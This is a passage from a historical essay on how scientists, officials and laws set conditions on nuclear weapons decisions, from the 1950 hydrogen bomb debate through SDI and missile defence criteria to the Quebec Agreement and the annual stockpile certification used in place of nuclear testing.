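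The public was more interested in asking the Soviets for an agreement. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, respondents approved of building the bomb by 73 to 18 per cent, but about half wanted the government to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. By March, 68 per cent favoured seeking international control before going ahead, and 23 per cent opposed it. Over three-fifths expected the attempt to fail, so many of its supporters must have thought that even a refusal would be useful.

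### The twelve physicists' pledge

On 3 February, at the end of a meeting of the American Physical Society in New York, twelve prominent physicists issued a statement about Truman's decision. They included Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, and Victor Weisskopf. The twelve called the bomb "a means of extermination of whole populations" and asked the United States to pledge not to use it first.

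This demand also depended on a rival's actions. The United States would pledge not to use the hydrogen bomb unless another country had already used one. A hydrogen bomb attack would be obvious, so the condition needed no secret monitoring. The United States could also have made and kept the pledge without Soviet agreement. The twelve set a simpler condition than Fermi and Rabi but asked for less, because Fermi and Rabi had wanted to prevent the weapon from existing. A country that had pledged not to use the bomb first could still build as many as it liked and break its word in a war.

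Bundy writes that nobody proposed this policy to Truman. But Truman watched Eleanor Roosevelt's television programme on 12 February, on which Bethe argued that America should declare that it would never be the first to use hydrogen bombs. Oppenheimer (1950), who was also on the programme, argued in remarks printed alongside the physicists' statement in *Fateful Decision* that the secret facts would be of little help to an enemy but were indispensable for understanding the policy. Lilienthal, another guest, recorded Truman's response that the country needed men of great intellect and their ideas, but had to balance them with "other kinds of people too".

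The proposal had some support inside the government. Kennan favoured it, but his paper did not reach Acheson until Truman had decided. Paul Nitze, who succeeded Kennan as head of policy planning at the State Department, thought the department should probably press for it. Bundy found that the proposal disappeared later that winter, as the military insisted on nuclear superiority that it could use.

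### The proposal to delay the 1952 test

In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a more promising design. By the spring of 1952 the United States was preparing a full-scale test at Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific. Vannevar Bush realised that a ban relying on the detection of tests had to come before the first test. After that, the Americans would know how to make the weapon, and the Soviets could hardly agree to remain without it.

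Bush sat on a panel that Acheson had convened to study arms control, together with Oppenheimer and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. The panel wanted to head off the autumn test and seek an agreement with the Soviets to ban all such tests, which would keep both countries from developing the bomb. According to Galison and Bernstein, Acheson did not expect this result. Bush took the case to him privately. Bundy was well informed as the panel's secretary, but for the same reason he was not a detached witness. Thirty years later, he praised Bush as the only man after Fermi and Rabi to grasp the point and act on it vigorously.

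Bush's proposal partly solved the problem of depending on a rival. Fermi and Rabi had asked the United States to give up the weapon if the Soviets did the same. The panel asked the United States to postpone testing first, and Truman could have ordered that without anyone's consent. But a delay to explore an agreement could last as long as the exploration continued. Officials who wanted the weapon had reason to suspect that the advisers who had opposed it in 1949 would never agree that the time was right to test it.

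The panel found no support in Washington. Acheson and the military wanted the political and strategic power they expected from the bomb, and even Smyth was now considering how to exploit the test for psychological effect. Nobody took the proposal to Truman. His response to a much smaller request gives some idea of its chances, although accounts conflict. Bundy writes that when it was suggested that the test wait until after the November election, Truman thought this would let politics interfere with national security. Galison and Bernstein report that Truman himself sought the postponement and gave up when advisers at the Commission told him that even a short delay would be too wasteful. The United States exploded the device on 1 November 1952, three days before the vote. If Galison and Bernstein are right, preparations were so advanced that the President could not get a delay of a few days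 for his own purposes, so the panel had little hope of getting one for diplomacy.

### What an offer might have achieved

Stalin would probably have refused a pledge in 1950. Bundy thinks the United States may have missed a great opportunity, but he does not claim that Stalin would have accepted. He saw no sign of Soviet hesitation, and thought the Soviet government had made its own decision during the same months or earlier. He was writing before the Soviet archives opened, but later testimony supports this view. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet bomb's designers, believed that Stalin would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness.

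The terms also favoured the United States, so Stalin had good reason to think that he would be giving up more than Truman. A ban would have preserved America's large lead in atomic bombs. Lawrence and the physicist Luis Alvarez were already warning that the Soviets had a strong incentive to pursue the hydrogen bomb instead, because catching up in atomic bombs would be difficult. The commissioners had also told Truman that America might be more vulnerable to the new weapon than Russia, since a ship could bring in a bomb too big for any plane.

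However, the offer left out the part of the 1946 plan that the Soviets had found hardest to accept, foreign inspectors on their territory. In 1963 the two governments agreed to ban atmospheric tests without requiring inspectors. The offer had only a small chance of success, but that was not a good reason to reject it, because the United States would have lost little by asking. If Stalin had refused, Truman could have published the refusal, as Dean suggested, and built the bomb with a stronger case to present to the world.

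The risk of waiting for a Soviet test depended on how much of its lead the United States would have lost in the meantime. Strauss believed that if the United States had started work only after a Soviet test, it would not have had time to catch up. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, disagreed in *The Advisors*. According to Bundy's summary, York compared the two countries' tests and found that the Americans could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still developed equivalent weapons in time, with a vastly superior stock of atomic bombs to protect them.

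The dates mostly support York. The Soviet device of August 1953, which alarmed Strauss, combined fission and fusion and was not a true hydrogen bomb. The Soviets first exploded a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the American device and twenty months after the Americans had tested a version that a plane could carry. The United States also had an alternative in a pure fission bomb about forty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which it set off two weeks after the 1952 test.

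A failed offer to the Soviet Union would have delayed the programme less than the long unilateral halt York was considering. Diplomats might have spent some months on the offer in 1950, when Los Alamos was still working on the old design, which calculations by Ulam and Fermi that year indicated would not sustain its reaction. If the theorists had kept working during the talks, a Soviet refusal would have set the programme back very little.

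The effect of an accepted pledge that also stopped theoretical work is harder to assess, because the designers disagreed about where the successful idea came from. Bethe attributed it to a series of accidents and an inspiration that nobody could have scheduled. Teller thought it grew naturally out of earlier work, so more effort would have produced it sooner. If Teller was right, a pause would have delayed the American bomb by a fairly predictable amount, whereas if Bethe was right, it might have caused no delay or a delay of many years.

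Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks no President could have avoided severe political damage if he had held back alone and the Soviets had then tested a hydrogen bomb. A conditional offer would have given Truman some protection, since he could have pointed to a broken Soviet promise. But he would still have had to explain why he had trusted Stalin, at a time when his critics were already asking who had lost China.

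Testing first may also have reduced the American lead. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that fallout from the 1952 test "may well" have shown Soviet scientists the key to the new design, that the fuel had to burn under strong compression. The British did learn this from the debris of the Soviet test in 1955, which proves that it was possible but not that the Soviets had done it three years earlier. If they had, the test that Bush wanted to postpone helped them catch up.

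## Technical criteria for deploying missile defences

When Truman promised in 1950 to keep working on atomic weapons until there was a "satisfactory" plan to control them, he left Washington to decide what was satisfactory. Paul Nitze, who had worked at the State Department during the hydrogen bomb debate, announced more exact conditions for missile defences in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. He was then advising Ronald Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz on arms control, and Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was researching ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Nitze said that defences must be feasible, able to survive an attack and "cost-effective at the margin". Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010) quotes him as saying that if the technologies could not meet these standards, "we are not about to deploy them".

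Nitze was a diplomat speaking for the government that would build the weapon, so the state was setting this condition for itself, in terms that engineers could at least try to measure. On 30 May Reagan adopted the condition in a secret directive, *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (White House 1985), which ruled out development and deployment "unless the research indicates that defenses meet strict criteria".

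The directive gave a reason for each test. If the Soviets could easily destroy a defence, they would be tempted to strike it first in a crisis. If they could overwhelm it cheaply, they would respond by building more missiles.

### The price of one more warhead

"At the margin" means that the test compares the cost of the next small addition on each side, not the total cost of the two forces. Suppose that adding one warhead costs the Soviet Union $10 million. An interceptor costs the United States $4 million, and US commanders fire two at each target in case one misses. Stopping the extra warhead costs $8 million, which is less than the $10 million spent to add it, so the defence passes.

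Now suppose the Soviets spend another $1 million on two decoys that American sensors cannot tell from the warhead, bringing the cost of their addition to $11 million. The Americans now have to fire six interceptors at three objects, at a cost of $24 million, so the same interceptor fails the cost test. The result depends less on hardware prices, which can be checked, than on how good the decoys are, which nobody could know before the Soviets had built them.

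People who disagreed about SDI therefore also disagreed about whether it would meet the criteria. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that most Soviet countermeasures would cost more than critics thought and would probably work less well. It also cited a Soviet source who estimated that a highly efficient countermeasure system would cost 1 to 2 per cent as much as SDI.

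Congress put both tests into law in November 1985. The defence authorisation act for the following year barred the government from deploying a strategic defence unless the President certified in writing that it was survivable and cost-effective at the margin, and Congress then specifically authorised the money. Unlike Szilard's petition, the act had legal force and specified who would judge whether the tests were met, although it gave that role to the President, whom the condition was meant to restrain. No President ever made the certification, and Congress repealed the requirement in 1996.

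### How officials softened the cost test

The Pentagon's leaders disliked the criteria. In *Early Benefits from SDI* (1986), a memorandum that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger approved that September, his under secretary for policy, Fred Ikle, called them "unjustifiably difficult". Ikle complained that SDI had to be cost-effective against countermeasures that Americans had only imagined, and that the Pentagon asked this of no other weapon. He was right about the double standard, but there was a reason for it. If the Soviets find a cheap way to beat a new tank, the United States has wasted the price of the tank, but if the cheap way to beat a missile defence is to build more warheads, the United States also ends up with more warheads pointed at it.

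In December Weinberger briefed Reagan on a first phase that the United States could begin deploying in 1993. It would have 210 satellites in low orbit, each carrying ten interceptors, and up to 1,000 interceptors on the ground. He then sent the White House a draft directive with a new criterion that a deployment be "an integral part of the whole system" that later phases would complete. Almost any first phase would have met this criterion, since the Pentagon would also design the whole system.

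*SDI Briefing*, a January 1987 memorandum by William Tobey and Steven Steiner of the National Security Council staff, reports that Weinberger feared opponents would use the cost test to defeat any plan, because a first deployment has large fixed costs that do not fit a comparison of one interceptor with one warhead. Tobey and Steiner thought this a legitimate worry. Strictly, a marginal test ignores fixed costs, but before the first deployment none of these costs has been paid, and officials could have argued for years over which to count.

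The staff had settled on what the memorandum calls "an uneasy compromise". They kept the criterion, stressed that it was much more than an economic concept, and deleted specific cost comparisons from policy guidance. Reagan's directive had already called the test "much more than an economic argument", so officials could keep quoting the original language without making the cost comparison that gave it meaning. The aim became weaker too. In 1985 a defence had to give the Soviets "a powerful incentive not to respond" with more offensive arms. In draft questions for the national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, the staff asked for the best case that the plan did not give the Soviets clear incentives to build more.

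They were stricter about survivability. When the White House asked how the satellites would survive an attack, the Pentagon's half-page answer counted 32 Soviet anti-missile interceptors and 20 anti-satellite weapons. It left out reloads for the interceptors and ballistic missiles reprogrammed to hit targets in orbit.

The staff also wanted to keep the criteria because they had "shielded us from criticism that SDI is destabilizing", and said that dropping the cost test completely would severely damage the programme politically. The historian Michael Krepon, writing for Arms Control Wonk, thinks Nitze meant the criteria to hold SDI back while he and Shultz negotiated deep cuts in missiles, because ambitious defences could not meet them and hawks could hardly object to common sense. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, presents him as sincerely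 wanting to move from offensive to defensive weapons. Whatever Nitze intended, by 1987 the criteria were protecting SDI's budget as well as delaying its deployment. Scientists who want a government to adopt their conditions should expect something similar, because a promise to deploy only what works is also a good argument for funding the research.

### The physicists' study of 1987

In April 1987 the American Physical Society published a study of the lasers and particle beams that SDI's planners hoped to use. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the study group, which had access to secret research. The group concluded that even in the best circumstances, scientists would need a decade or more of intensive work before anyone could make an informed decision about whether such weapons would be effective and could survive an attack. Chemical lasers, among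 the most mature candidates, needed to be at least a hundred times more powerful. The SDI office called the conclusions unduly pessimistic.

The group said that nobody could yet apply the government's own tests to beam weapons. It did not say that the weapons were impossible or that the government should stop pursuing them. In his directive, Reagan had expected the first development decisions in the early 1990s, but the group estimated that an informed decision could not come before the late 1990s.

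The physicists were well suited to judge whether a defence met Nitze's criteria, since they had access to the secret data and did not work for the SDI office. (Thousands of other academics had already pledged to refuse its money.) But they had no formal part in the decision, and they had studied beam weapons just as the Pentagon was turning to satellites that fired small rockets. These satellites, planned for Weinberger's first phase, would have destroyed missiles by collision, so supporters of early deployment could accept all the study's findings and still press for deployment.

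The United States never deployed Weinberger's first phase. The criteria may have helped to prevent it, since officials thought in 1987 that abandoning them would be too damaging. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a sceptical Congress and then the end of the Cold War also helped. No design got far enough for the President to have to say whether it met the criteria.

### Clinton's four criteria

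By the late 1990s the US government was worried about a few missiles from North Korea or the Middle East. Bill Clinton's administration planned 100 interceptors in Alaska, at an estimated cost of about $25 billion. On 22 July 1999 Clinton signed the *National Missile Defense Act of 1999*, which made it national policy to deploy an effective system "as soon as is technologically possible", with no condition beyond working technology. Clinton said the next day that he had not yet decided to deploy. He would decide in 2000 on four criteria, which the Arms Control Association listed as technological readiness, the threat, cost and arms control, so he might decide against deploying even a system that worked.

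Clinton did not attach a number to any of the four criteria. In his signing statement, Clinton (1999) required that a system be "cost-effective" but omitted Nitze's "at the margin", and so dropped the comparison with an enemy's costs. In April 2000 the council of the American Physical Society proposed a stricter condition. It said the United States should not decide to deploy a system unless analysis and intercept tests had shown that it worked against the countermeasures an attacker could reasonably be expected to use.

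The first intercept test, in October 1999, hit its target. The next two, in January and July 2000, missed. On 1 September, Clinton announced in *Remarks at Georgetown University* (Clinton 2000) that he would not authorise deployment. The Pentagon had held only three of nineteen planned intercept tests, had not yet tested the interceptor's booster rocket, and had not resolved questions about countermeasures. He said the country should not go ahead "until we have absolute confidence that the system will work", a standard no weapon could meet. *National Missile Defense* (2000), a White House fact sheet issued the same day, required only "further confidence", which almost any successful test would have provided.

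### Whether the criteria bound Clinton

There are good reasons to think Clinton used the criteria to justify a choice he already preferred. The system would have broken the ABM Treaty, Russia had refused to amend it, and the NATO allies that would have to host its radars wanted to keep the treaty. Clinton spent much of the speech on these problems. Deferral also had very little downside for him, since by his account the system would be ready in about 2006 or 2007 whether he committed to it then or his successor did so the next year.

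The Heritage Foundation's *Clinton's Failed Missile Defense Policy* argued that technical limits did not explain Clinton's decision not to deploy missile defences in 2000, because he had inherited a promising programme in 1993 and scrapped it. Even if that is a fair account of 1993, it only explains why the technology was still immature in 2000.

There is also evidence that Clinton might have deployed the system. His administration had put money for deployment in its long-term budget in January 1999 (Congressional Research Service, 2001), and had chosen a design and a site. If all three tests had hit their targets, then two months before a presidential election he would have had to refuse a system that worked in its trials and that Congress had endorsed by a wide margin. His only remaining reasons would have been foreign objections, and he had said that no other nation could have a veto over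 American security. He might still have deferred, but it would have been much harder. The misses probably did raise the chance that he would hold off, so the technical criterion had some power in Dahl's sense, though treaty politics might have been enough to make him defer without it.

The criterion constrained the government's decision mainly because a missed intercept is public and hard to reinterpret. Nobody could call the July 2000 test a hit, whereas officials in 1945 had been able to call the centre of a city a military target. Clinton still decided how many hits would be enough.

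### Deploying first and improving later

The criteria lapsed when the President who had set them left office. George W. Bush had promised during his campaign to deploy a defence. In December 2001 he announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which removed the arms control criterion. On 17 December 2002 he ordered the first interceptors into service by 2004. Six days earlier an interceptor had failed to separate from its booster in a test, making the record five hits in eight attempts. The tests had used only a few simple balloons as decoys, so the physicists' condition of April 2000 was not met either.

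Bush used a different test from Clinton's, and did not claim that the system had passed Clinton's. Under his test, the United States would field a modest capability and improve it as the technology developed. Weinberger's 1987 draft had used much the same reasoning, that a first phase was acceptable if later phases could build on it. Such a standard is hard to fail because nobody expects the system to be finished.

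Bush had some reason to depart from Nitze's cost test, which Nitze had designed for a Soviet Union that could add hundreds of warheads. North Korea could not do that, and if it ever fired a single missile, a defence that worked half the time would be very valuable. This could justify a lower standard, but Bush would still have needed to defend that standard openly and specify what result would count as failure.

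### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a defence of the whole country against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, revived the idea of interceptors in orbit, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes as its most contentious element. These interceptors would ram missiles during the boost phase, the few minutes when the missiles' engines are burning.

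The Congressional Budget Office's figures from May 2026, which TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes, allow a rough version of Nitze's test. Because satellites in low orbit keep moving away from the place they are meant to watch, the United States would need 7,800 of them, at an average of $22 million each, to engage ten missiles launched at once. That is 780 satellites, or about $17 billion, per missile. If the fleet had to grow in proportion to the attack, an adversary could add one missile for far less than $17 billion and force the United States to spend that much on more satellites, which would need replacing about every five years.

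The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, set his own condition in April 2026, when he told a House subcommittee that if boost-phase interception from space "is not affordable and scalable, we will not produce it", according to Breaking Defense's *Golden Dome czar signals space-based interceptors not guaranteed, as DoD weighs cost* (2026). Aviation Week noted the change in tone, since the interceptors had until then been an intrinsic part of the plan.

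Guetlein's condition sounds like Nitze's but is weaker. A weapon is affordable if it fits the buyer's budget, even when the enemy can defeat it for a hundredth of the price. "Scalable" might cover the enemy's response, but Guetlein did not define it. His own office will also decide whether the interceptors are feasible. He says that outside estimates misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon has kept it largely secret and refused the budget office's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Like the physicists in 1987, the budget office had the expertise and independence to act as judge, but unlike them it could not see the secret data.

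The programme has staged tests. In August 2026, twelve contractors passed the first of four milestones, which was tested on the ground, though they did not all have to demonstrate the same things. Flight tests begin in 2027. If the Pentagon then drops the interceptors, it may be hard to tell whether the condition was the reason, because funding is also in doubt. In September the Senate majority leader indicated that Congress was unlikely to provide the extra $18 billion that Trump had requested for 2027. The budget office calculated that dropping the interceptors would cut the system's cost from $1.2 trillion to $448 billion, but that the system would no longer match Trump's order (Defense One, 2026).

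Guetlein has also narrowed the programme's first goals. By 2028 it is to defend against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. The physicists Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They doubt the smaller goals too, because even a limited strike could involve a dozen missiles and tens of warheads, with sophisticated countermeasures. They rely partly on a 2025 American Physical Society report that they both helped to write. According to that report, the ground-based system Bush deployed will not reliably stop more than a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures during the next fifteen years.

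Lamb and Grego also write that no American system has yet been shown to be capable of intercepting even one long-range missile under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack. In 2000, Clinton wanted to know whether his system could work reliably "under realistic conditions". By their account, it still has not met that standard, more than twenty years after the first interceptors were installed in Alaska.

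### Three in a million

None of these officials set a numerical threshold that a defence had to meet. The best-known threshold of this kind comes from the Manhattan Project. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air, or in the hydrogen of the sea, and burn up the planet. Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton. According to the usual story, Compton decided that the work should stop if the chance of this was more than about three in a million, and the physicists then calculated that it was slightly less.

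The only evidence for the number is an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in March 1959, after interviewing Compton, some seventeen years after the conversation in Michigan. Historians have not found the figure in any wartime document. Compton did not give it in his memoir three years earlier. He set a stricter condition there, writing that no one must ever make the bombs unless Oppenheimer's team reached a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. Buck may have misunderstood him, or he may have offered her a figure to convey how small a risk he would have accepted.

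The physics does not give a probability of disaster either. Hans Bethe, who did some of the first calculations, found that a fusion reaction in air could not sustain itself, and he later denied that anyone had put odds on it. The theorists compared the energy that fusion would release in hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always greater, which gives a safety margin. A figure like three in a million would have had to include the chance that the theorists had made a mistake, and it is hard to see how they could have shown that this chance was so small.

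Compton's condition, with or without the number, had a better chance of binding than most of the demands made in 1945. He was in charge of the work and could have stopped it, and no official wanted the atmosphere to ignite. But the theorists who judged the risk were also designing the bomb, and secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from checking their work. In a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller concluded that a runaway reaction was unlikely at any temperature. They added that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that further work was highly desirable.

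## Conditions written into agreements and law on nuclear weapons

Few of the people who set conditions in the 1940s, apart from Arthur Compton, had a formal role in the decision, but the British government did. In the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt promised that neither country would use the atomic bomb "against third parties without each other's consent". The United States therefore needed Britain's consent to use the bomb on Japan.

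Unlike Szilard's petition, the clause gave someone the role of judging whether its condition was met, and that judge had some leverage. The judge was Britain, a foreign government that already knew the secret and could give its own answer. It had leverage because it had scientists at Los Alamos and was helping the Americans buy up the world's uranium.

### How Britain gave its consent

Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, traces how the two governments applied the clause. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, who represented Britain on the Combined Policy Committee, told London that the Americans would soon need Britain's views on using the bomb. Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, discussed the form of the consent, and Churchill initialled a text on 1 July. Three days later the committee met, and Stimson explained what Truman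 might tell Stalin. The State Department's minutes record the consent in one sentence, in which Wilson stated that his government "concurred in the use of the T. A. weapon against Japan" (T. A. stood for Tube Alloys, the project's British code name). The consent did not limit the number of bombs, name a target or ask for a warning. It covered Nagasaki as well as Hiroshima, and would have covered further attacks.

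The clause arguably bound the United States. A state bound by a condition can still act once it has met that condition, and the Americans asked for consent and received it a month before Hiroshima. Officials in Washington had not felt obliged to ask the Chicago scientists for anything.

The clause may instead have been a formality. The British official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing thought that the British government regarded its own opinion as more or less irrelevant and hoped that consenting readily would earn it atomic cooperation after the war. Hymans disagrees with them about Churchill's motives, but he also finds it hard to imagine Britain vetoing a bombing that the Americans were determined to carry out. Asking for Britain's consent also caused no delay, because the answer arrived before the first bomb was tested.

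In Dahl's terms, the clause had power over whether Washington asked. Whether it had any over the bombing is unknown, because Britain never refused.

Some British officials had doubts. Anderson was deeply concerned about how the Americans would use the bomb. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to Stimson on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Cherwell, the science adviser, assured Churchill in March 1945 that the Americans would make some proposal about the danger of an arms race before they used the bomb. If Churchill had consented only on condition that Japan receive the warning Halifax suggested, Truman would have had to either give the warning or break a written promise to an ally.

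But only Churchill could use the clause, and he refused to inform the full Cabinet or the Chiefs of Staff about the project. He wrote "What can they do about it?" beside one of Anderson's pleas to tell more people. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister during the Potsdam conference, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the bomb.

Historians disagree about why Churchill consented so readily. Barton Bernstein and Martin Sherwin think he wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Hymans argues that Churchill cared about a lasting union of Britain and the United States, and saw the bomb as little more than a larger explosive until he received the full report on the New Mexico test on 22 July. Hymans's account fits the dates better, since Churchill's best-known remarks about the bomb's power come from 22 July or later. If Hymans is right, Churchill gave up a veto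 nearly three weeks before he understood the power of the weapon it covered. On either account he had no wish to refuse, so the Americans risked little by asking him.

### How the consent clause ended

The clause did not last long after the war. At a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee in late 1945, the new Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, said that the provisions of the Quebec Agreement "would be completely superseded" by a new document, according to the State Department's minutes. In a working paper, Groves and Anderson proposed requiring consultation before use instead of consent. Leading senators learned of the clause in 1947 and were appalled that a foreign government had a say over American weapons. Britain gave up the clause in January 1948 as part of a new arrangement that promised a limited exchange of technical information.

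That history is the best evidence that the clause had some force. American officials would have had less reason to bargain it away if they had thought they could ignore it. Its loss mattered to Britain in December 1950, when Attlee flew to Washington because he feared that Truman might use atomic bombs in Korea. In the communiqué after their talks, Truman stated only a "desire" to keep him informed.

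### The Joint Chiefs' price for a test ban

In the debate over nuclear testing, officials attached conditions to restraint as well as to weapons. In 1958, President Eisenhower's science advisers told him that the United States could monitor a test ban and would be safer with one. This advice contradicted both the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, according to a history from the National Academies. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

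President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to ratify the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff would support it only with four safeguards: a vigorous programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and a better ability to detect Soviet cheating. Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders written assurances on these points, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

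The Chiefs had leverage that the scientists of 1945 had lacked, because their open opposition might have defeated the treaty. They could also return to Congress every year and complain if the money stopped. It helped that the government could meet all four conditions by spending more on nuclear weapons and monitoring. The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, about two-thirds of them after the treaty.

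It is less clear whether the Chiefs changed what Kennedy did. The treaty allowed underground tests, and he had already said that the United States would continue them. The first safeguard therefore partly matched his existing plans, although his assurances made it harder for him or a later president to let the testing programme lapse.

### The 1992 law

Congress wrote a condition on nuclear testing into law in 1992. The law, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), forbids underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", at which point "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted".

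Szilard's "unless" did not specify what Truman should do once Japan had refused to surrender. Congress avoided that ambiguity by stating that a foreign test would end the ban. It was also easy to tell whether this condition had been met, at least for larger tests, because seismometers around the world can detect an underground nuclear explosion.

Its weakness was that any foreign state could lift the prohibition by conducting a nuclear test, for any reason. India tested in May 1998, and Pakistan followed the same month. India was not the rival that most worried American planners, but its test ended a ban that had been in force for less than twenty months. The law contains no way to restore the ban if foreign testing stops. The sentence remains in the *Testing of nuclear weapons* section of the U.S. Code, but it no longer prohibits testing.

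The United States has nevertheless not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992. The law doesn't explain why it has not tested since India's test, because the ban no longer applied. Even without the ban, the United States would almost certainly not have tested during the months it was in force, because Bill Clinton had extended the 1992 moratorium in 1993 and wanted a treaty to end testing everywhere.

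American interests are a better explanation. The United States had conducted more tests than any other country and recorded them with better instruments, which is why its simulations are so good. If everyone resumed testing, Russia and China would have more to learn than the United States.

### Clinton's sixth safeguard

On 11 August 1995 Clinton announced that he would seek a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that banned even very small nuclear explosions. He attached six safeguards. The first five largely updated the Chiefs' 1963 list, replacing underground tests with a research programme called stockpile stewardship. Under stewardship, scientists check the weapons through computer simulation, inspection and experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

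The sixth safeguard gave the laboratories a part in deciding when the country might test again. It works in four steps:

1. The directors of the weapons laboratories, the Nuclear Weapons Council and the head of U.S. Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, advise the Secretaries of Defense and Energy on the stockpile.
2. The two Secretaries inform the President if they can no longer certify high confidence in the safety or reliability of a weapon type.
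3. This matters only if the Secretaries consider that type critical to the nuclear deterrent.
4. The President, in consultation with Congress, "would be prepared" to leave the treaty and conduct whatever tests the problem required.

The directors start this process but do not decide its outcome. The Secretaries could disagree with them, or decide that the faulty weapon was not critical. A president who was "prepared" to withdraw could still stay in the treaty and retire the weapon. The safeguard also did not stop a president from leaving for other reasons, since the treaty lets any member withdraw if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger.

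Clinton wrote the safeguard partly to reassure senators who feared that the country would be left with unreliable bombs. The Senate rejected the treaty anyway in 1999, by 51 votes to 48. The treaty has never entered into force, so no president has had to use the withdrawal clause.

### The laboratory directors' yearly report

Clinton also ordered a yearly certification of the stockpile, and Congress made the assessments a legal duty in the defence authorisation act for 2003. *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, a section of the U.S. Code, sets the current rules for the head of Strategic Command and the directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Each official assesses the weapon types they are directly responsible for.

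| Deadline | Who acts | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| During the year | Laboratory directors | Assess the weapons, and have "red teams" from the other two laboratories challenge the results |
| 1 December | Directors and the head of Strategic Command | Report to the Secretary of Energy or Defense, and to the Nuclear Weapons Council |
| 1 February | The two Secretaries | Send every report to the President "without change", with their own comments and conclusions |
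| 15 March | The President | Forward everything to Congress, with any comments |
| 30 March | Directors and the head of Strategic Command | Brief the defence committees, if the President missed his deadline |

In the report, each official must determine whether any underground nuclear tests are "necessary" to resolve the problems found. An official who considers tests necessary must name them and explain why nothing else would work. The officials must also identify tests that are not necessary but "might have value", and say how ready the country is to carry them out.

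This procedure would have prevented much of what went wrong in 1945. A Secretary who held back a report, as Groves and Harrison held back Szilard's petition, would now break the law. The President receives the experts' own words instead of a summary, and Los Alamos National Laboratory emphasises that the Secretaries pass the letters on "unaltered". If the President does not forward them, Congress still hears from the directors.

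But the law does not make the President's decision depend on the answer. It does not forbid a test that the directors consider unnecessary, or require one that they consider necessary. The directors officially judge a technical question, but no statute requires the President to act on their judgment, so legally it only informs him.

The annual assessment may do more in practice. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, says the testing moratorium is based on the continuing assessment that tests are not needed. Presidents of both parties kept to the moratorium. If a laboratory director had reported one December that only a nuclear test could settle a doubt about a major warhead, Congress would have known by March, and the President would have had to explain why he was relying on a weapon its designers doubted.

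A finding that no test is needed has less force, because it removes only one reason for testing. In 2020, according to press accounts, officials in Trump's first administration discussed a test that might help in arms talks with Russia and China. The laboratories could not have answered that argument by examining warheads. The directors can therefore probably push a reluctant president towards testing more easily than they can hold back one who wants to test.

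The laboratory directors are also not fully independent, because their laboratories would design the tests and collect the data. That gives them a reason to favor testing, which makes their decades of reports against it more credible. But the laboratories are also paid to make tests unnecessary. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees them, requested $4.2 billion for the research behind stewardship in fiscal 2026. A director who reported that this research could not replace testing would be admitting that it had failed in its main purpose.

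### Trump's instruction to test

At the end of October 2025 Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War to begin testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". The Exchange Monitor pointed out that he had named the wrong department, because NNSA would conduct any nuclear test. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he thought the President meant "system tests", which would not include nuclear explosions (Madhani, 2025).

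In a November 2025 letter, Senators Rosen and Heinrich (2025) wrote that the laboratory directors had found no need to resume explosive testing, including in that year's reports. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy had agreed. The Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* reports that Brandon Williams, Trump's choice to run NNSA, had told senators in April that he "would not advise testing" but that the decision was above his pay grade.

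Trump did not dispute any of this. The directors report on whether American weapons need a test, and his stated reason for testing did not depend on their answer. His reason was closer to the condition in the 1992 law, which allows the United States to test if another country does. India's tests had lifted the law's ban long before, so he did not need to prove that anyone else had tested.

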